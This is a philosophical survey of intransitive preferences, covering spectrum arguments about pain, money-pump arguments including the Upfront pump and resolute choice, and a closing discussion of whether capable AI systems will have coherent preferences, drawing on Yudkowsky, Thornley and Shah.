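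Huemer instead explains why people might wrongly judge torture to be worse than an immensely long mild pain. People often judge how bad something is by how much aversion they feel when they think of it, and aversion doesn't grow in proportion to large numbers. A billion years of pain may be a thousand times worse than a million years, but nobody feels a thousand times more aversion. People would therefore underestimate how bad the long mild pain is, whether or not it is worse than torture.

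Voorhoeve's explanation casts doubt on the steps, and Huemer's on the comparison of the extremes. But people can notice a slight relief, consider it, and still conclude that the extra time matters more. The puzzle also doesn't need numbers that nobody can imagine. Rachels's headaches all fit into a day, and Handfield uses a list of only twelve experiences, from a month of excruciating torture through food poisoning, flu and migraine to a mosquito bite that lasts for years. Handfield thinks the bite is surely much better than the torture. The two explanations are good reasons to be less confident in the judgements, but they don't show which of them is false.

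Pummer, in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, asks instead whether the judgements fit together once transitivity is out of the picture. His argument compares every pain with the same two years of torture:

1. Three years of torture are worse than two.
2. If some period of pain is worse than two years of torture, then a long enough period of slightly less intense pain is also worse than two years of torture.
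3. A finite number of slight reductions leads from torture to the pain of a hangnail.

It follows that some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture, which most people deny. The argument does not assume transitivity. It needs only the second claim, which Pummer thinks anyone who accepts the steps of the original series should also accept. If enough extra time outweighs a slight relief when we compare two neighbouring pains with each other, it would be strange if no amount of time could outweigh it when we compare each of them with torture. Judgements of badness would then be hypersensitive to small differences in intensity.

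Transitivity and the steps of the series together imply the second claim, so the claim may seem plausible only to people who already believe in transitivity. Pummer replies that it is much weaker than transitivity, since it covers only pains of nearly the same intensity, and that it is appealing because it treats like cases alike. A believer in the Essentially Comparative View can still insist that what matters changes when torture is part of the comparison. Pummer concludes that the series gives some reason to reject transitivity, but only a weak one, because the judgements behind it were already in doubt.

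### Gaps instead of circles

Pummer's argument has the form of a sorites paradox, in which many harmless-looking steps lead to an absurd result. Removing one hair never seems to make a head bald, but removing them all does. Some sorites arguments trade one feature against another, as the pain series does. If the hair covers slightly less of the head at each step, but there is much more of it, eventually there is only an extremely dense ponytail growing from one square inch. The rest of the head is bald, although no single step seemed to make it bald.

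Mozaffar Qizilbash and Christopher Knapp use vagueness to defend transitivity. As Handfield explains their proposal, a longer pain is worse than a slightly more intense one if both are awful or neither is. This can fail where a series of pains passes from awful to not awful. Because "awful" is vague, there is no definite place where this happens, and people can't find the step that fails. Handfield is doubtful, because one of two borderline pains could still be definitely worse than the other.

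Handfield proposes that the ranking is incomplete, because some neighbouring pains are unranked, or "incommensurate". For example, someone might accept most of the steps but hesitate between years of flu and a longer period of migraine. They keep whichever of the two they already have, even when offered a small bonus to switch, which is a sign that the two are unranked rather than tied. If they also hesitate at one other step, they can judge the mosquito bite better than the torture without violating transitivity.

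One gap would not be enough to preserve transitivity. Suppose the only gap is between flu and migraine, so that neither is better than the other. Migraine is better than the mosquito bite, the bite is better than torture, and torture is better than flu, through the steps in between. Transitivity then implies that migraine is better than flu, which contradicts the gap. With two gaps, the pains in the middle need not be better or worse than those at either end, so this chain does not form.

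Gaps don't resolve the difficulty with Nebel's mixed lives so easily. If two lives are comparable, and one is bad while the other is not, then the bad one is surely worse. So if A is bad, and B is either worse than A or incommensurate with it, B must be bad too. Repeating this argument along the sequence shows that Z is bad, even if there are gaps along the way. To avoid this conclusion, someone who relies on gaps has to deny that a bad life is always worse than a comparable life that isn't bad. For this reason Nebel tentatively prefers an answer based on vagueness.

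People's confidence about each step also needs explaining. When options are hard to compare, as with the genius of Bach and of Einstein, people usually feel torn or disagree, but in the spectrum cases they nearly all lean the same way. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, explain this by letting incommensurability come in degrees. There are often several reasonable ways to weigh duration against intensity, and each gives its own permissible ranking. One option is better than another only if it is higher in every permissible ranking, and "almost better" if it is higher in nearly all of them.

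Almost better can run in a circle when better can't. Let P1 be a short agony and P4 a very long mild pain, with P2 and P3 in between. Suppose that everyone reasonable draws a line somewhere between terrible and bearable pain. Any bearable pain is better than any terrible one, and on the same side of the line the shorter pain is better. There are three places to draw it:

| Where the line falls | Best to worst |
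|---|---|
| Between P3 and P4 | P4, P1, P2, P3 |
| Between P2 and P3 | P3, P4, P1, P2 |
| Between P1 and P2 | P2, P3, P4, P1 |

Two of the three rankings put P1 above P2, two put P2 above P3, and two put P3 above P4, but all three put P4 above P1. If two-thirds counts as nearly all, P1 is almost better than P2, P2 than P3, and P3 than P4, while P4 is simply better than P1. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with reasonable rankings in place of voters. A longer series makes the steps more convincing, because it is easy to mistake near-unanimity for unanimity. Rachels's series has 26 pains and 25 places to draw the line, so 24 of the 25 rankings agree with each step.

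This is the best account of why each step seems right when at least one of them isn't, but it doesn't prove transitivity. Hájek and Rabinowicz assume that every permissible ranking is transitive, and unanimous agreement among transitive rankings must be transitive too. They also admit that any complete and transitive ranking that fits the case needs a threshold, where a slight relief outweighs any amount of extra time. This is the hypersensitivity that Pummer finds implausible. Their proposal makes it easier to accept, because the rankings place the threshold at different points, but every ranking still has one.

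### Does value that depends on the alternatives break transitivity?

Handfield argues that one can accept the Essentially Comparative View and keep transitivity by asking which outcome is better *given a particular set of options*. Transitivity then has to hold for each set separately, but it doesn't require a verdict from one set to carry over to another.

In the circle of worlds with Alan, Betty and Chico, each verdict came from a different pair of options. When all three worlds are available, Temkin's measure of harm ranks B first, with A and C tied for second, and this ranking is transitive.

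Temkin objects that people want to reuse their conclusions. Someone who has found apples better than bananas, and bananas better than carrots, should be able to infer something about apples and carrots in a new choice. Handfield thinks this benefit is overrated, and that it matters more for every choice to include at least one option that is not worse than any other. Transitivity within each set guarantees this when the number of options is finite. Handfield adds that requiring verdicts to carry over between sets would threaten more than transitivity. Adding World C reverses the order of A and B, so if both verdicts carried over, each would be better than the other, which even Temkin rules out.

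John Cusbert also argues that comparative value is compatible with transitivity, but points out that comparative value changes how goodness guides decisions. If outcomes are good only relative to a set of options, a person choosing must know which set counts, for example whether it includes options that will come up tomorrow.

This defence works well for the circle of worlds, where adding an option changes who has been harmed. It is much weaker for the pain series, because agony seems worse than a very mild pain whether or not the 24 pains in between are available. If what matters depends only on the two pains being compared, the circle remains even when the set of options stays the same, as it does for "more ertnog".

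### What has to go in the torture and mosquito-bite case

Anyone who holds that "better" is transitive has to reject either the judgment that two years of torture are worse than an extra mosquito bite a month or one of the intermediate comparisons that link the two. Neither the argument from meaning nor the arguments of Nebel and Pummer show which to reject.

Huemer, like total utilitarians, gives up the judgment about the two ends of the series. Few people can accept this, but it keeps the judgment at every step and requires no thresholds.

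The alternative is to give up a step, and Pummer describes two ways to do this. The first is to say that extra time matters less and less, so that beyond some point even a vastly longer pain is hardly any worse. A case that Pummer credits to Caspar Hare shows how strange this would be. You are about to toss a coin. On heads you die at once, and on tails you suffer for a very long time and then die. Someone offers you a deal: if the coin lands heads, you get a chocolate bar to eat before you die, but if it lands tails, your suffering lasts a million times longer. If extra time has almost stopped mattering, you should accept. The second way is to say that at some point a slight drop in intensity outweighs any amount of extra time, so that a slightly milder pain is better even if it lasts a billion times longer.

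This second option is easier to accept if "better" can be incomplete or vague. Its defenders then don't have to say that the slightly milder pain is better, or identify the step where the series fails. But they must accept that at some steps, the milder pain would not be definitely worse however long it lasted. That is hard to believe of any particular step, but it is easier to believe than that a bite a month could be worse than torture, or that 26 people could all become better off by exchanging the same 26 pains. Incompleteness is therefore the most plausible of these responses.

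## Can an agent with circular preferences be made to pay for nothing?

In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published a story, which they credited to Norman Dalkey, about an academic whose preferences among three jobs run in a circle. *Money-Pump Arguments* retells it with a dean who takes bribes. The candidate can have one of three contracts:

| Contract | Position | Salary |
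|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because at each step the higher rank is worth more than $500 of salary. But C pays $1,000 more than A, which is too much to give up for prestige, so the candidate prefers C to A. The dean first gives the candidate contract A, then charges $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate ends up with the original contract and is $60 poorer, but still prefers C to A, so the dean can start again.

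This is a money pump, because the candidate has paid for a contract they could have kept for free. A money pump counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. Anyone can lose money to a swindler who knows more than they do, and that loss isn't evidence that their preferences are at fault.

### How foresight stops the standard pump

The dean's scheme relies on a candidate who treats each offer as if it were the last. A candidate who knows what is coming can work out where each choice leads:

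| Swaps made | Final result |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C, less $20 |
| 2 | B, less $40 |
| 3 | A, less $60 |

If the bribes are too small to reverse any of the preferences, the candidate prefers each result to the one above it but also prefers the first to the last.

Backward induction means starting from the final choice and working back. At the third offer, the candidate would have B less $40 and could swap it for A less $60. They prefer A to B, so they would accept. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A less $60, while refusing it would leave them with C less $20. They prefer C to A, so they would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C less $20, while refusing it leads to A, so they accept. They pay one bribe and become an assistant professor on $6,000, an outcome they prefer to the one they started with.

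Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* shows that the same defence works for a circle of any length and any number of rounds. An agent who correctly predicts where the first swap will lead will make that swap only if they prefer the result to what they already have.

A plan without such a prediction is not enough. A candidate might decide that B is a good result and plan to stop after two swaps. But once they have B, the dean offers A for $20, and they accept because they prefer A.

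### When the dean repeats his offers

The candidate escapes because the dean gives up after a refusal. In 1997 Rabinowicz showed that a more persistent exploiter can pump an agent who uses backward induction. Suppose the dean will make exactly three offers and, if the candidate refuses one, will repeat it at the next stage.

At the last stage the candidate always accepts, because they prefer what the dean is offering and no more offers follow. At the second stage, they know they will make one more swap whatever they do now, so accepting adds one swap to the total. That moves them one row down the table, to a result they prefer, so they accept this offer too. At the first stage, accepting leads to three swaps and refusing leads to two. The candidate prefers A less $60 to B less $40, so they accept and pay $60 for the contract they already had.

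This reasoning assumes that the candidate would choose rationally at every later stage, even after an irrational choice. But someone who has just acted irrationally has some reason to expect to do so again. Suppose the candidate predicts that if they accept the first offer, they will foolishly refuse the other two and end up with C less $20, but if they refuse it, they will choose sensibly and get B less $40. They prefer the second outcome, so they should refuse the first offer. Accepting it would then be irrational, which means they predict foolish choices only after an irrational one. Their predictions are therefore consistent, and the pump fails.

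Rabinowicz replies that in a short series of choices, an agent can dismiss an earlier lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, doubts that this covers every case. The agent must also predict what they would do after refusing twice. Two isolated mistakes in a row would be quite a coincidence, so it would be more likely that the agent tends to choose badly.

Dougherty's own pump doesn't depend on predictions. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and has a pint of each. A seller offers to swap her vanilla for strawberry, her strawberry for chocolate, and her chocolate for vanilla, charging a little money for each swap. Each swap gives her a pint she prefers to the one she gives up, whether or not she accepts the other two. If she accepts all three, she again has a pint of each, but less money.

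This simpler version works only for goods that people can hold several of at once, so it cannot work for a candidate who can hold only one contract. It also requires that Jones's preferences between flavours stay the same however much she has of each, and that accepting one offer doesn't cause her to accept another. If accepting the first would lead her to accept all three, she should refuse it.

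### Paying at the first offer

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents the Upfront Money Pump, which doesn't depend on what an agent would do after an irrational choice. The candidate again has contract A, and the dean announces up to three offers. The dealings end as soon as the candidate accepts one, and a candidate who refuses all three keeps A for free.

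| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, less $20 | They will get B |
| 2 | B | They will get C |
| 3 | C | They keep A |

The last column comes from working backwards. At the third offer, the candidate would accept because they prefer C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less $20 now and B later. The candidate prefers A less $20, so they pay the dean $20 to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

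At every stage, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. This allows a proof that relies on the candidate's rationality only after rational choices:

1. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then the candidate reaches the second offer without having done anything irrational, and still has reason to trust their own judgement.
2. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. Then they can expect to choose rationally at the third offer and get C. But they prefer B, which they could have had by accepting, so refusing the second offer is not rational after all.
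3. They would therefore take B at the second offer. But they prefer A less $20 to B, so refusing the first offer is not rational either, which contradicts the first step.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that nothing prevents accepting the first offer from being rational, since a candidate who expects to end up with B otherwise has a good reason to pay. This answers the objection that both choices at that offer could be irrational. The same proof fails for the persistent dean, because accepting his first offer leads to further offers, and if accepting were irrational, the candidate could no longer be sure what they would do next.

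*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) came close with an earlier case, in which an agent with circular preferences uses backward induction and misses out on a sure gain. Suppose the candidate has A, and the dean offers to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A plus $20. This time a refusal ends the series. If the candidate prefers C even to A plus $20, they would refuse the last swap. Anticipating this, they would also refuse to swap B for C, and therefore A for B. They keep A, although accepting all three swaps would have left them with A plus $20. They have paid nothing, but the Upfront pump turns the missed gain into a payment.

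The pump also works for longer circles. Suppose an agent's preferences match Rachels's judgements about his 26 pains, and the agent is due to suffer pain A, the year of agony. The exploiter first asks for a dollar to leave things as they are. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer B, then C, and so on up to the very mild Z. The agent foresees accepting B at the next offer and considers B worse than A, so they pay the dollar to keep the year of agony.

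The losses can be as large as the exploiter likes if the agent will always pay one more cent to move to a preferred option, however much they have already lost. In the version for three options, the last offer is C for 1 cent, the one before it is B for 2 cents, and the one before that is A for 3 cents. If this pattern continues back far enough, the first offer is A for $1,000,000.02. The agent prefers each offer to the one after it, so they accept the first and pay over a million dollars for what they already had, and the exploiter never makes the other hundred million offers.

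Few people would care as much about a contract after losing a fortune as before, so this version of the argument assumes unusually stable preferences. For the basic argument, as the philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out, it is enough that the agent pays any amount for something it could have kept for free.

### Keeping to a plan

The candidate can beat the Upfront pump by refusing all three offers. If they are sure to refuse C at the end, the first two refusals are easy. Refusing B then leads to A, which they prefer, and refusing to pay $20 leads to A for free. The last offer is harder to refuse because it is a straight choice between A and C, and the candidate prefers C. Anyone who argues that the candidate can keep A without paying must therefore explain why the candidate would turn down C.

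Edward McClennen's answer is resolute choice, which means adopting a plan for its result and carrying it out even when one would have chosen differently without the plan. At the start, a resolute candidate compares all four results: A, A less $20, B and C. A less $20 is a poor choice because A is preferred to it and to everything it beats. The candidate therefore adopts a plan leading to one of the other three. Rabinowicz adds that this works only if at least one result is worth choosing from the full set. If an option is unacceptable whenever another is preferred to it, no plan is justified.

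In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks what could make a resolute candidate keep A at the last offer:

- *Acting against their preference.* The candidate still prefers C but keeps A. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference already takes in everything the candidate cares about.
- *Changing their preference.* Adopting the plan makes the candidate prefer A to C. They then escape by giving up the circle, which is what the argument says they should do.
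- *Losing the ability to accept.* The plan makes it impossible for the candidate to take C. Gustafsson replies that people can usually still break their plans. If they could tie their own hands, this would be an extra option at the start, and a version of the problem could make it too expensive to use.

Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resoluteness. He writes that a resolute agent "is not a robot" and decides at each stage whether to continue with the plan, so being resolute doesn't change the problem. He sees resoluteness as a form of self-control that people have to different degrees and can train. He thinks it is good to have, but that rationality doesn't require it.

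A candidate could also remember which options they have turned down and never take anything worse than one of them. By the last offer they have turned down B, which they prefer to C, so the rule forbids C and they keep A. The rule works, but it makes the candidate refuse C because of B, which is no longer available.

The pumps rely on the assumption that the rationality of a choice does not depend on parts of the decision tree that can no longer be reached. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability. The candidate may still remember every offer and use what they have learned from it. But if the remaining options are the same, they should not choose differently because of options that are gone.

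The case for this assumption resembles the case against honouring sunk costs: having turned down B is no reason to turn down C, just as having paid for a cinema ticket is no reason to sit through a bad film. But the assumption is easier to accept for people whose preferences fit expected utility theory, because the plan that looks best to them at the start is also the one they would follow step by step. For someone with circular preferences, the two plans can differ, and a defender of such preferences may conclude that the whole plan matters, not the individual steps. Following the whole plan saves the candidate the $20, but they must then refuse C when the only other option is A, while insisting that they prefer C. This is an awkward position for anyone who thinks that all three preferences are correct.

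Arif Ahmed proposes an escape that starts from the first offer instead. Under his rule, self-regulation, agents avoid, where they can, any option that might lead to a result they would not have chosen from the full set at the start. Since A minus $20 is such a result, the candidate refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the three-step proof still shows that this refusal is irrational. He also constructs a money pump that the rule doesn't stop.

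Suppose the candidate has a ticket that gives them A, B or C with equal probability. The dean offers to leave them alone for $20. If they refuse, he will wait for the draw, then offer to swap the contract they won for the one they prefer to it, for $40. Suppose they would pay that much to swap A for C, B for A or C for B. Refusing then leads to an equal chance of each contract, less $40, while paying now leads to the same chances, less only $20. So they pay, although they could have kept the ticket for free. Self-regulation doesn't help, because both outcomes are worse than the free ticket and the candidate expects to end up with one of them.

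### Describing the options more finely

Sometimes a circle disappears when we describe the options properly. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different options, one cowardly and one not, so Maurice's preferences do not form a circle.

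The candidate could redescribe their options in the same way. They prefer A less $20 to B, but they might not prefer "A less $20, when I could have kept A for free" to B. They would then refuse to pay at the first offer. But if people could always do this, no set of preferences would count as circular, so a ban on circular preferences would forbid nothing. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may care about cowardice, but Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care, for its own sake, about having lost the chance to keep A. The candidate knows at the first offer that they would not keep A for free anyway, since they would go on to accept B.

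That is his least convincing reply. Many people hate being cheated, and it isn't obvious that this is irrational, even when they can see that they would otherwise have made some other bad choice. Gustafsson admits that he relies on a judgement about what people may rationally care about, which goes beyond a purely formal theory of decisions. Still, if a candidate refuses because they dislike being pumped, that added dislike protects them, and their original three preferences do not.

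Levy uses Maurice's case against a simpler argument that Gustafsson published in 2013. In that argument, there are no bribes, and the candidate chooses once from all three contracts. Whichever they choose, they prefer another, so they can never be satisfied. Levy objects that preferences between pairs need not determine a choice among three. Maurice can happily choose Rome when offered all three holidays. Even someone without Maurice's reasons might prefer C to A when those are the only options, but not when B is available too.

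This is a good objection to the one-off choice. It is weaker against the Upfront pump, where the candidate compares only two results at a time once they have predicted their later choices. To use the objection there, the candidate would have to say that the other results still affect the comparison, even though they never expect to get them.

Levy also raises the worry that exploiters are too rare to matter. Gustafsson thinks their rarity is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whether they happen to meet an exploiter. The money pump is a test of the preferences, and it can reveal a problem with them even if nobody ever carries it out.

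### Does everyone have a price?

An agent can be money-pumped only if it would give something up to get an option it prefers. The money-pump argument assumes that anyone who prefers A to B prefers it by some margin, so that A with a small enough loss is still better than B. The loss can be money or anything else the agent cares about, such as a few minutes of its time.

If money comes only in whole cents, even one cent might be too much to ask, but the exploiter can ask for a small chance of losing a cent instead. The exploiter then gets the money only some of the time but still risks nothing. The assumption excludes an agent who always puts money first and uses the preferences among A, B and C only to break ties. But the three preferences hardly matter to such an agent, and it would be strange to defend circular preferences by making them so weak.

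The argument could also be accused of begging the question if its only complaint were that someone with circular preferences always ends up with an option to which they prefer another. A defender of circular preferences could simply deny that this is irrational, and the story of the dean would add nothing. The complaint has to be the narrower one that the candidate pays $20 and gets nothing in return, since A less $20 is just A with money taken away.

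For this reason, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz are not satisfied with a money pump by John Cantwell, in which the agent can choose any of A, B and C but always ends up paying for an option they could have had for free. An agent who starts with A might end up paying a little for C, which they still prefer to A at that price. They have chosen badly, but it is not clear that anyone has exploited them.

The narrower complaint also answers the objection that money pumps prove too much. Imagine that someone offers you one dollar after another, without end. You can stop at any time and keep the money, but if you never stop, you must return it all and pay a fee. You prefer more money to less, which is rational and transitive. Yet wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. If missing a sure gain were always a sign of irrational preferences, everyone who prefers more money would be irrational.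 But your preferences don't force you to pay the fee, because if you foresaw that you would accept every offer, you would refuse the first.

### Pumping preferences without a circle

All these pumps need a circle of strict preferences. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste has no such circle, just two ties and a preference for three lumps over one. At some steps of the Upfront pump, this drinker has no reason to accept.

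Small charges can turn these preferences into a circle, and the Upfront pump then works. Suppose a cup with one lump is free, a cup with two lumps costs 1 cent, and a cup with three lumps costs 2 cents. The drinker prefers three lumps to one by enough to pay the 2 cents. But they can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so they prefer one to two and two to three because the cup with less sugar is cheaper.

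The extra assumption is that any small cost breaks a tie. This is plausible for the coffee drinker, but it is a special case of transitivity, so relying on it partly assumes what the argument is meant to prove. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent if the trip to Boston costs a dollar. Gustafsson suggests treating indifference that survives a small cost like a gap in the ranking, which requires a different money pump.

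A second method uses lotteries instead of charges. Suppose a wheel can stop on red, blue or green, and each lottery gives the drinker a cup with the number of lumps shown:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lottery 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lottery 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Lottery 2 is just as good as Lottery 1 on red and blue, and better on green, where it gives three lumps instead of one. In the same way, Lottery 3 is better than Lottery 2 because of blue, and Lottery 1 is better than Lottery 3 because of red. The drinker's preferences form a circle among the lotteries, though not among the cups.

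This method assumes that one lottery is better than another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some case that has a chance of happening. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts this principle but shows that the method doesn't always produce a circle. If the drinker is certain that the wheel will never stop on red, Lottery 1 loses its advantage over Lottery 3.

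Preferences may also depend on what happens. Mongin imagines a climber choosing among Mont Blanc at 4,810 metres, Monte Rosa at 4,633 and Gran Paradiso at 4,061, who doesn't know how fit they will be in a year. All three climbs will be equally dull if the climber is in excellent shape, and equally horrendous if they are in poor shape. They will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if they are moderately fit, and even then they won't care about the smaller differences in height. Lotteries based on the climber's fitness therefore contain only one strict preference, which is too few for a circle. Basing the lotteries on a wheel doesn't solve the problem, because the climber's fitness remains uncertain. Mongin concludes that the method is valid but limited. The method seems safe for the coffee drinker, whose taste for sugar doesn't depend on the colour of the wheel.

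Transitivity can also fail because of a gap in the ranking. To rule this out, Gustafsson argues that gaps themselves are irrational. His example is a person who has an apple and can't rank it against an orange, even when either costs a cent or two. An exploiter announces up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

| Offer | If the person accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Apple, less 1 cent |
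| 2 | Apple, less 2 cents |
| 3 | Orange |
| 4 | Orange, less 1 cent |

At the fourth offer, the person might keep the apple or take the orange and lose a cent, since they prefer neither option to the other. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave them with the orange less a cent, which is worse than the free orange, and cannot lead to anything they prefer to the free orange. Gustafsson concludes that they should take the free orange. At the second offer, they might accept and get the apple less 2 cents, or refuse and get the orange. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave them with the apple less 2 cents, and cannot lead to anything they prefer to the apple less 1 cent, so they pay a cent to keep the apple.

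The extra assumption here is a rule of caution against taking any course that might turn out worse than the alternative and cannot turn out better. But someone can avoid paying by deciding to keep the apple unless they come to prefer something else. They never do, so they refuse all four offers without acting against a preference. Gustafsson replies that taking the orange at the fourth offer would not be irrational, so rationality can't require them to keep to the plan. He also holds that the rule applies even to a person who is certain of keeping the apple, which is hard to accept because such a person has nothing to be cautious about. The candidate with circular preferences cannot avoid paying so easily, because keeping A for free means turning down C at the last offer, and they prefer C to A.

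## Does exploitability show anything about value, or about capable AI?

The Upfront Money Pump makes a good case that the job candidate's preferences are irrational, because the candidate pays $20 for a contract they could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses money pumps only to show that something is a requirement of rationality. Some philosophers go further and conclude that betterness itself cannot be circular, and some AI researchers conclude that capable AI systems won't have circular preferences. Both conclusions need additional premises.

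### From rational preference to value

The argument about value goes like this:

1. Circular preferences are irrational.
2. If you know which of two things is better, it isn't irrational to prefer it.
3. Suppose A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Someone who knew this and preferred accordingly would have circular preferences. They would be irrational by the first premise, but not by the second.

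So betterness can't form a circle.

The second premise fits what *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* calls an "attractively simple picture", in which a rational agent tries to judge accurately which available options are better. Temkin can't easily reject it, because on his account "better" just means what an impartial judge would have most reason to rank higher.

Huemer uses the pump a little differently, as something that needs explaining. A person who believes in the circle pays for three swaps and ends up with what they started with, minus the money. They have clearly made a mistake. Each swap was reasonable if the judgement behind it was true, so Huemer thinks the most likely explanation is that one of the judgements was false.

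With three simple swaps, though, another explanation is that the person didn't look ahead. The Upfront pump rules this out, since the candidate there foresees everything and still pays. Someone who believes in the circle then has to blame the candidate's way of choosing, and say that the candidate should have made a plan to keep A and stuck to it.

A more basic reply is that being worse off for acting on a judgement is no evidence that the judgement is false. A patient who rightly believes that a surgeon has a poor record may lose sleep and pay for a second opinion, but the surgeon's record is still poor. The reply is especially strong here because the dean could collect the same payments from people who rank the contracts in a circle whether or not that ranking is correct, so the payments are no evidence either way.

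Defenders of the money pump argument can answer that the payment is only a symptom. The real defect may be that circular preferences can't settle a choice, because whichever contract the candidate has, they prefer another. But if value itself were circular, it couldn't settle the choice either, and it would be odd to blame the candidate for that. Philosophers who believe in moral dilemmas, where every available act is wrong, already accept that value sometimes fails to guide us. Someone who thinks value must always be able to guide choice has a reason to reject circular value, but that reason doesn't depend on the money pump.

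Someone convinced by Rachels's series of pains can also reverse the argument by keeping the second premise and rejecting the first. On this view, a person who ranks the pains correctly and is money-pumped is unlucky, not irrational. The argument should therefore persuade people who find the circle only mildly attractive, but it will do little to persuade Rachels. The case of the 26 people who exchange the same 26 pains is better evidence about value, because it involves comparing how well off people are, without considering what anyone would pay.

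Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only part of transitivity, because, as Mongin notes, the classic money pump works only against cycles of strict preference. To rule out a case like Temkin's populations, where two outcomes are tied, the argument would also have to assume that when two outcomes are equally good, any small loss to one makes it worse than the other.

### Why some researchers expect capable AI to avoid circles

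The best-known exploitability argument about AI comes from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a diner whose preferences among pizza toppings run in a circle. The diner pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, ending up with the original topping and one penny less.

Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better. Here the diner could have kept the first slice. The loss can also be time, and it can happen without anyone cheating. In an example from Steve Omohundro, who made an early version of the argument, a traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time taking taxis from one city to the next.

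To get a prediction about AI, Yudkowsky adds a claim about how such systems come about. His Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that strong and general optimisation should remove any waste that people could easily foresee, because finding a better alternative takes little computation. He thinks perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so a very capable system might still cycle among options in ways too subtle for people to notice. He also gave a 75% chance that a system powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival would have gone through this kind of optimisation.

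Many writers on AI safety have drawn a stronger conclusion, that advanced systems will act as if they maximise expected utility. To act this way, a system must have preferences that satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The last two are about gambles. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to having B for sure when A is likely enough, and prefers B when C is likely enough.

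An agent with no circular preferences can still violate any of the four. Much of the dispute about "coherence" in AI is about completeness and has no direct bearing on circular preferences.

### What the theorems assume

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy the four axioms. Their theorem isn't about exploitation. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the other theorems AI researchers cite shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy.

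The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a capable agent will have no circular preferences. A policy tells an agent what to do in each circumstance it might observe. By the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a nonzero probability. But the theorem can't show that a capable agent will have no circular preferences, because it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

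That leaves the money pumps, which rely on premises about how an agent chooses. Thornley's main target is the pump for completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still can't if the egg comes with a small fee. It might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg less the fee. Thornley's remedy, which also blocked the Upfront pump, is never to choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. The agent has turned down the egg, so it won't take the egg less the fee. Keeping the album doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg less the fee.

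Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows all the offers in advance, uses backward induction and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out B, for being worse than A, when the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. But an agent that foresaw that both remaining options were worse than A would never have turned A down.

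An agent with circular preferences loses this protection. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, foresight might well lead it to turn down A because it prefers C. Thornley's policy then rules out B and forces the agent to take C, even though it prefers B to C. The policy therefore protects circular preferences only by making the agent act against them, which it doesn't do when preferences are merely incomplete.

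Yudkowsky replied that anyone can charge an agent with circular preferences a penny for each trade, so one trip around a circle of three options costs it three pennies. He added that where an agent has no preference, an exploiter can swap its goods in whichever direction is useful. Thornley answered that the first argument rules out only circular preferences, and that the policy deals with the second. Others noted that an agent with no preference between two things doesn't have to accept a swap.

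Another critic, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, offered a theorem. Suppose an agent has a fixed price it would pay to move from any situation to any other, with a negative price meaning that the agent would have to be paid to move. If no exploiter can profit by taking the agent on a round trip, the agent's preferences can't form a circle. For example, an agent that would pay $2 to move from A to B and $3 to move from B to C must demand at least $5 to go from C back to A. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only circles, which is far from showing that an agent maximises expected utility.

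So the two sides are closer on circles than their argument suggests. But under Shah's theorem, an agent is exploitable whenever its prices add up to a profit for someone else, which assumes that the agent will pay each price when the offer arrives. That assumption can fail, as it did with the job candidate who foresaw the dean's offers and stopped after one bribe.

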